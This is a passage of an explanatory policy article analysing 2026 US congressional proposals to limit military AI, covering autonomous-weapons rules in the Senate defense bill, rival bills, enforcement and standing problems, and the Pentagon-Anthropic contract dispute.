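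### A reservation for war instead of a waiver

Section 1647 has no waiver, so it looks stricter than both Slotkin's bill and the Pentagon's own directive.

But the committee added a "rule of construction", an instruction on how to interpret the section. It provides that nothing in the section prevents "the lawful use of military capabilities and platforms". That part is fairly harmless, because a use that broke the section would not be lawful. The rule also provides that the section does not prevent the military from rapidly developing and deploying AI systems in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war.

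The United States was fighting Iran when the committee wrote this second part, so a secretary who wanted to field a weapon before its reviews were complete could cite the war as justification. He would not have to certify anything, show that the weapon makes no more errors than people do, or notify Congress. Slotkin's waiver requires all three, and some critics thought even this waiver was too permissive.

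A judge might treat the instruction as a guide for unclear cases and still enforce the explicit bans. But disputes over fielding a weapon in wartime rarely reach a judge, so the Pentagon's own lawyers would probably make the final decision.

The committee also described the section as "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature". It set no end date and asked for yearly reports until January 2037, so it presumably expected the rules to last at least a decade.

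### Reviews, tests and incident reports

According to Arms Control Today, the draft would codify the directive's existing review process. It keeps the two stages, before development and before fielding, and many of the same criteria, but changes who does the reviewing. The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage, including the under secretary for policy both times. The committee would give both reviews to a single official, either the under secretary for research and engineering or another official the secretary chooses. That official would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

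Emil Michael held that under secretary's post during the dispute with Anthropic. Even if he objected to a weapon, the secretary could apparently choose someone else to review it. The draft is weaker on this point than Slotkin's bill, which would probably have locked in the 2023 directive and its three approvals.

In other respects the committee's process is tougher. Each approval would expire after three years, and weapons the Pentagon had approved or exempted under the directive would eventually need a new review. Under the directive, a weapon needs another review only if developers change it substantially. But the draft treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, so one review could cover a whole family of drones.

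The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure that each weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers would look for unexpected behavior and check that later software changes had not weakened safety features. The director's office is separate from weapons developers, which should make its tests more credible. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have to do much more work with far fewer people.

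The committee's draft would create an incident repository that has no equivalent in Slotkin's bill. It is modeled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. The military would have to report malfunctions and cases where a system picked a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Operators could also report doubts about a weapon "without fear of reprisal". Over time, these records could show how often AI weapons go wrong in the field, which is hard to learn from trials alone. The draft does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

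### Which systems the rules would reach

The committee tried to cover targeting software, which Slotkin's bill left out. Section 1647 applies to AI that helps confirm a target, track a designated target or work out how to strike it, or that supports a person's decision to engage it. Operators would need regular training in identifying targets manually, and the system would have to keep records, as far as practicable, of how it selected targets. Investigators of a mistaken strike could then find out what the software had recommended and how the operator responded.

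But two details could exclude much of this software. The draft defines confirming a target as checking a "potential target" that somebody or something has already proposed, so software that only suggests targets might not count. The draft also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems" from its main requirements. That seems to describe a program like Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons. The committee probably did not intend to include targeting software in one subsection and exempt it in another, but a Pentagon lawyer could use the contradiction to argue that the software is exempt.

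A similar problem affects the definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee copied the directive's definition and added that a weapon does not qualify "solely because" it uses "autonomous terminal guidance to acquire and track a target class". Terminal guidance steers a weapon during the last part of its flight. A target class might be a model of tank, and a person would choose it before or at launch.

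Under the 2023 directive, choosing which model of tank a weapon will attack is not enough to make the weapon semi-autonomous. The committee's wording could entirely exempt a missile that flies to an area, finds a tank of the chosen model and hits it. A drone that circles for an hour looking for tanks would probably still be covered, because it does more than terminal guidance. The two could be difficult to distinguish, and manufacturers would have an incentive to describe their products as missiles.

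Elsewhere in the section, the committee exempted weapons with terminal guidance only if a person had "individually designated" the target. That exemption would be largely unnecessary if choosing a class of targets were enough, which suggests the two provisions came from different drafts. Negotiators could resolve the conflict by deleting either provision, but the results would be very different.

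### The rest of the committee's AI package

A separate section, 1653, sets requirements for human oversight of the use of force. Its title resembles the official title of Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), so the section may include some of his proposal.

Most of the other AI sections are meant to help the Pentagon use more AI. They would create a shared system for deploying AI agents, which are programs that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, and set binding security standards for agents by December 2027. They would also add models to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Kelly and Republican Senator Tom Cotton secured a study of whether troops lose essential skills by relying on AI.

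A section that bears more directly on the dispute would require the Pentagon to buy AI models competitively, under contracts that let it move its data and programs to another supplier without "unreasonable technical, contractual, or financial barriers". If the Pentagon could switch suppliers easily, one supplier's refusal would do less damage, and the Pentagon would have less reason to call that supplier a security risk.

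The draft also provides for a military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Arms Control Today describes this as a mandate, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary refers to "permitting" it.

### The rival bills

Schiff, Gillibrand and Kelly each proposed a bill. Schiff had been drafting safeguards on autonomous weapons and domestic spying since March. Kelly's bill with Subramanyam focused on human judgment in the use of force.

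Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on 2 June, was much stricter on weapons than Slotkin's bill. It would generally ban fully autonomous weapons, while Slotkin's would allow them with enough human judgment. Gillibrand's bill would still let semi-autonomous systems defend against missiles and identify or rank targets. It would also require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations, and to notify Congress. The bill would make it Pentagon policy that AI supports rather than replaces human judgment, including in decisions to detain people, a subject Slotkin's bill does not mention.

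In July, Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Tom Barrett (R-Michigan) and Sara Jacobs (D-California) proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers both autonomous weapons and other systems that use AI, but only in the use of force, so it would not limit domestic surveillance. The Pentagon would have to identify a person responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

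The bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for decisions to use these systems to kill. Because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough, and nobody would have to approve each shot. A stricter rule, lasting five years, would require a commander or operator to verify every target using a second source, or data that did not come exclusively from AI.

Under this rule, an officer who received a suggestion from targeting software such as Maven would have to check it against another source, such as a scout's report. When software proposes targets every few minutes, those checks would slow the military down considerably. For a drone that chooses its targets after launch, the rule might amount to a temporary ban, since nobody could verify a target the drone had not yet found. The bill exempts missile defenses and similar systems, where a delay of seconds could be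 fatal. It also requires a report on how often the new procedures delayed or prevented the use of force, which would give Congress some evidence about the drawbacks of human checks.

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment that would cut off funds. This could make a limit easier to enforce, because officials who spend money against Congress's orders can be disciplined or even prosecuted. Slotkin's bill has no penalties of its own.

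### The House leaves the details to the Pentagon

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House version directs the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and military AI and to consider many of the issues in the Senate draft. Arms Control Today describes the House version as less specific than the Senate draft and more deferential to the department.

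The next day, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. The House provision would therefore add little to his order, except that Congress would impose the duty to consider certain issues. The Pentagon could still obey the law if it considered an issue and rejected it.

This approach is defensible because Congress can easily make mistakes when it writes technical rules, as it did with targeting software and target classes in the Senate draft, and the Pentagon can correct its own policy much faster than Congress can amend a law. But an order to update a policy does not stop the Pentagon from loosening it, which is what worried Gallego and others about the rewrite. Nor would it stop a future secretary from changing the policy again.

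### Votes and status in December 2026

The defense bill stalled over the Iran war, not AI. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats blocked the committee's bill on 14 July because they objected to the Trump administration's handling of the war. The vote to proceed was 50–46, short of the 60 that Senate rules require.

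The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* had presented the bill as a continuation of the committee's "strong bipartisan work", but most Democrats voted against it on the floor because of the war. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that supporting any defense bill meant "de facto supporting this war".

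House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification rules, to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, but Senate Republican leaders did not have the votes to pass it.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's defense bill with the Senate committee's draft, so the full Senate had apparently not yet passed its own. In December, Senate leaders tried to combine the defense bill with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Majority Leader John Thune filed a motion on 3 December to advance a placeholder bill that could carry the package. He said the defense bill had "come together" well enough to pass if there was a bill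 to carry it, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

Four days later, on 7 December, there was still no deal on the package. *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Representative Salud Carbajal, a California Democrat, expected negotiators to release the defense text that day, and that the Senate had scheduled a test vote on the placeholder bill for the evening. Thune said committees from both chambers and both parties had agreed on the bills in the package. But House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right Republicans, called the Senate's package "a mess", according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026).

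Thune's remarks suggest that negotiators had settled most of the NDAA by then, probably including the AI sections. They could have kept the Senate committee's prohibitions, replaced them with the House's instruction to update the directive, or written a compromise. If they chose the House's approach, little or nothing of Slotkin's bill would become law in 2026. If Congress passes no defense bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the Senate draft will lapse along with S. 4113, and Slotkin will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control the House.

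## What a statute does that a contract cannot, and the reverse

If Congress passes some version of Slotkin's limits, they will bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplies its AI, which a contract with Anthropic could not do. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the current approach "regulation by contract". The Pentagon and each supplier negotiate rules that bind only the two of them. But a company that controls its own model can sometimes block a forbidden use before it happens, and a law cannot do that by itself.

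| | A developer's contract limit | AI Guardrails Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The Pentagon, when it uses that developer's models | The whole Pentagon, whichever model it uses |
| Who can lift it? | Both sides by agreement; the Pentagon can also end the contract and buy elsewhere | Congress; for autonomous weapons, also the secretary of defense, for up to a year at a time |
| Who would notice a breach? | The developer, if it can see how the Pentagon uses the model | Pentagon staff, an inspector general or Congress, but apart from waiver notices the bill requires no reports |
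| What follows a breach? | The developer may be able to end the contract or claim money | The bill sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue |
| How long does it last? | Usually until the contract ends (two years in Anthropic's 2025 agreement) | Until Congress repeals it |

### How a statute would enter existing contracts

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon do whatever the law allows, so a new prohibition would narrow every such contract without anyone renegotiating it. For example, an agency might buy phone location records and use Google's model to identify people who attended a protest. Google's contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", and the agency can argue that the search is lawful because it bought the data. If Slotkin's bill became law, the most natural reading of its surveillance clause would make the search illegal, and Google's contract would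 then no longer allow it.

Slotkin's bill would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI regardless of who made it, so it would also apply where no supplier has set any limits. The Pentagon could train a model itself or download an "open-weight" model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. That developer usually cannot see who is running the model or switch it off.

A week before Hegseth's deadline, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Anthropic could not constrain the government by keeping its limits, because the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else. He was largely right, since by May the Pentagon had agreements with at least seven other companies, although some had negotiated their own limits.

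The contracts would also have the law's weaknesses. If the secretary waived the ban on a particular autonomous weapon, using a model in that weapon would become lawful, so the contract would allow it. The Senate committee's version of the surveillance clause, which exempts anything lawful, would add almost nothing to such a contract.

The Pentagon has to obey a statute whether or not its contracts mention it, but including the law in a contract can change who can act on a violation. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, explains that OpenAI generally could not sue to defend other people's Fourth Amendment rights but could treat a violation as a breach of its own agreement. The same reasoning should apply to Slotkin's bill. A developer would want the contract to say that the Pentagon *will not* use the model unlawfully,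 since a clause saying only that it *may* use the model lawfully gives permission and is not clearly a promise.

### Who could enforce the bill?

The AI Guardrails Act, as published by the U.S. Senate, contains no penalty, funding cut-off, inspector or right to sue. The Pentagon's inspector general could still investigate a violation, and congressional committees could hold hearings, but someone would have to tell them about it. A separate bipartisan Senate bill might help. Vincent reported in October that the bill would direct the secretary to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

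When a law gives people no right to sue, they can sometimes still go to court over it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency action that harms them. That act excludes military authority exercised "in the field in time of war", which would probably keep most disputes about autonomous weapons out of court. For someone challenging surveillance, the difficulty would be proving that they were surveilled.

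Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has "standing". That person must have suffered a concrete injury, or be about to suffer one. The injury must be traceable to the challenged conduct, and a court must be able to remedy it. Standing is very difficult to establish when surveillance is secret, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013).

The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists' organizations and human rights groups who regularly spoke to people abroad. They challenged section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act on the day Congress enacted it in 2008, arguing that the government was reasonably likely to intercept their conversations. The Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending". It described their fear as a chain of guesses, because they would have to show that:

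- the government would soon target their foreign contacts;
- it would use section 702 and not some other method;
- the special surveillance court would approve;
- the government would succeed in intercepting those contacts' messages;
- the plaintiffs' own messages would be among them.

The plaintiffs also pointed to money they were already spending, such as on measures to keep their communications confidential. The Court answered that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that might never come. The plaintiffs objected that if they could not sue, nobody could, but the Court held that this was not a reason to let them sue. Months later, as the Congressional Research Service (2013) noted, reports of the government's surveillance set off a public controversy.

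A protester in Detroit who sued under Slotkin's bill would have much the same trouble. She would have to show that the Pentagon had her phone's location records and had singled her out. She would also have to show that it had used AI, because the bill does not stop an analyst from finding her with ordinary software. Her case would also depend on whether the Pentagon had an individualized legal basis, which it would probably keep secret.

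A leak could solve her problem. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge the bulk collection of phone records because a document leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the government was collecting records from the group's phone company. Criminal defendants can also learn of a search when prosecutors use the results, which is how the two Supreme Court cases on location records began. But an intelligence agency that profiles protesters may never prosecute any of them.

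Slotkin could have reduced the problem by requiring the Pentagon to tell people, after some delay, that it had used AI to monitor them. A right to sue would not have been enough by itself, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive.

### What a developer can do about a breach

A developer can easily show that a breach of its own contract harmed it, but it may never learn of the breach. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. OpenAI says its classifiers and cleared staff let it check for breaches, though it has not revealed how much of the classified work they can monitor.

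Even a developer that learns of a breach may not be able to stop it. According to Tillipman, a company in a dispute over an ordinary federal contract typically has to keep working and seek relief later, usually in money. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of deal that falls outside the standard system for contract disputes and leaves the developer with only the remedies it negotiated. If the military gets a model through Palantir, some limits may instead be in the developer's agreement with Palantir, which could make them harder to enforce against the Pentagon.

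The developer's strongest contractual threat is to withdraw the model, but by the time it does so, the forbidden use has happened. The government may also refuse to accept the withdrawal. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

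Civilian agencies may get similar power through their contracts. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* quotes draft purchasing rules that would give the government an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. A company that granted such a license might lose the right to withdraw its model.

Technical limits are more useful because they can prevent a breach before it happens. If OpenAI's classifier stops an analyst from profiling protesters, nobody has to discover a breach or prove it in court. Slotkin's bill has nothing comparable, although the Pentagon could build such a check itself. But a technical limit lasts only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it, and in a June memorandum Trump told agencies to make sure that suppliers could not block systems the military needs. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that he hoped the government would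 work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

Contracts have some advantages over legislation. OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days and published a stricter surveillance clause three days after announcing it, while Slotkin introduced her limits in March and Congress still had not passed them by early December. A developer can also demand the same terms from Immigration and Customs Enforcement or the FBI, which her bill does not cover. And if OpenAI's contract does fix the rules as they stood in February 2026, its limits would hold even if Congress later loosened surveillance law.

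### If the bill were law and a developer wanted more

Suppose Congress enacts Slotkin's bill as written, and a developer then insists that a person approve every strike that uses its model. The Pentagon refuses, saying that its commanders set each drone's area, time limit and kinds of target, and that this is an "appropriate" level of human judgment under the new law.

The Pentagon could buy from someone else, which even Anthropic agreed it was free to do, according to the ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The bill also would not stop Hegseth or a successor from designating the developer a supply chain risk. It regulates how the Pentagon uses AI, not how it treats suppliers, and would not change either of the laws used to designate Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, the Pentagon would not need to show that the developer had a bad motive.

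Passing the bill might weaken Anthropic's position. During the dispute, according to Lawfare, Emil Michael called the company's stance "undemocratic" and said the Pentagon would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Congress had passed very little on the subject at the time. With the bill in force, Michael could say that Congress had considered autonomous weapons and chosen a looser limit than Anthropic wanted.

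The developer could reply that Congress had set minimum restrictions on the Pentagon without limiting what further restrictions a supplier could ask for. That seems right, since a law restricting the customer does not oblige anyone to sell. But the bill does not say so, and one sentence preserving a supplier's right to negotiate stricter terms would have made this much harder to dispute.

A developer that asked only for terms matching the statute would be in a stronger position, because the Pentagon could not complain of losing any lawful use. The Pentagon might still resist, because the developer could then treat a violation of the law as a breach of contract.

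### Liccardo's proposal to bar retaliation

Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, tried to protect developers directly by amending the Defense Production Act. He wanted to bar federal agencies from retaliating against suppliers of "high-risk technologies" for trying to limit their use "in ways to mitigate the risk to United States citizens". He said that agencies must not punish such companies with supply chain risk labels or orders under the act (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute*, 2026).

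In a speech published by his office as *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026), Liccardo said the government had a right to ignore Anthropic's advice or choose another company, but he objected to punishing Anthropic for seeking limits.

The House Financial Services Committee rejected the amendment 16–25 on 4 March, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not "jam" an answer into this bill. The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, said the Defense Production Act was meant to manage scarcity, and he worried about "undercutting all government authority". He added that some supplier will always object to some defense uses, and that buying for those uses does not make the government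 punitive.

Hill's last point is true of ordinary purchasing, which Liccardo had already said he would allow, but it does not justify a designation that also restricts what other contractors may use. Some senior Republicans also seem to have been uneasy about the confrontation. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* reports that Senators Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell joined two Democrats in a private letter urging the two sides to resolve the dispute and asking the Pentagon to extend its deadline.

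The amendment would have been difficult to apply. Someone would have to decide whether an agency was retaliating or had just chosen a different product. Hegseth explained his motives on social media, but most officials will not. The reference to "United States citizens" might also exclude some limits. Anthropic's surveillance limit clearly fits that wording, but its weapons limit fits less well if the weapons are for use abroad. The company could still argue that unreliable weapons endanger American troops.

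The committee did approve other restrictions on the Defense Production Act. In April it voted 41–0 for a bill that would let the president use the act to put government orders first only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That might have made Hegseth's February threat harder to carry out, but perhaps not by much, because presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at a time. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. The changes the Congressional Research Service describes would not limit supply chain designations.

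In June, Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, offered a more modest proposal as an amendment to the defense authorization bill. It would require the Pentagon to notify domestic suppliers with a facility security clearance when it acts on a supply chain risk affecting them, and to let them respond, according to the House Armed Services Committee (2026). Anthropic had such a clearance. The amendment would let a company in its position argue its case, but the Pentagon could still designate it a supply chain risk.

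### Who should set the limits?

On the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Castro (2026) argued in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that neither side should decide the limits on military AI. Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to "ad hoc negotiations between a Cabinet secretary and a CEO" because they exclude the public and the result depends on who has more leverage. If the Pentagon can remove a limit by threatening a company's contract, he wrote, people will treat the limit as negotiable. He also warned that companies might respond to such pressure by leaving the federal market or stripping safeguards from their models.

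Rozenshtein makes a similar case by asking readers to imagine that there is a different president in 2029 and xAI refuses to let the administration use its models to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law. People who admired Anthropic's stand would presumably want the government to be free to replace xAI. Rules made by Congress would not depend on whether the public liked a particular chief executive.

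Congress often fails to make the decisions left to it. Liccardo told his colleagues that Americans had waited 30 years for a basic data privacy law. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon decides in practice, because anything the law does not forbid remains lawful.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. If Congress failed to act, the system could not be deployed. But a divided Congress could also block a system that most of its members thought useful, which is a real drawback when the Senate can hold up an entire defense bill over an unrelated war.

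The administration thinks the executive should decide. After the D.C. Circuit let Anthropic's designation stand in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company," according to Fox News. AFPI's objection to suppliers keeping a veto over lawful operations supports the same view. Military officials also see classified information that Congress and developers often don't, and they may have to change the rules within hours.

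This is a fairly good case against relying on companies, but it applies much less to Congress. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Michael himself said that Congress writes the laws and agencies comply. A president might still object that a law on how to use weapons in battle intrudes on his command. That objection would be much weaker against Slotkin's surveillance clause, which concerns people inside the United States.

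Companies keep their freedom to refuse regardless of who wins this argument. Castro and Rozenshtein both want Congress to set the rules, but they accept that a company may decline to sell. Washington Technology points out that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that an agency buying ordinary commercial software starts from the seller's standard terms. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do to them.

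Rozenshtein and Liccardo both compare AI to a fighter jet but reach different conclusions. Rozenshtein writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. Liccardo says the military should listen to the company that builds the jet about when to use the brakes.

Amodei's case for the weapons limit rested mainly on reliability, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. His case for the surveillance limit rested mainly on rights. Setting that limit is closer to choosing missions, and Anthropic has no special expertise that would entitle it to make that choice for the country, though it can still refuse to take part.
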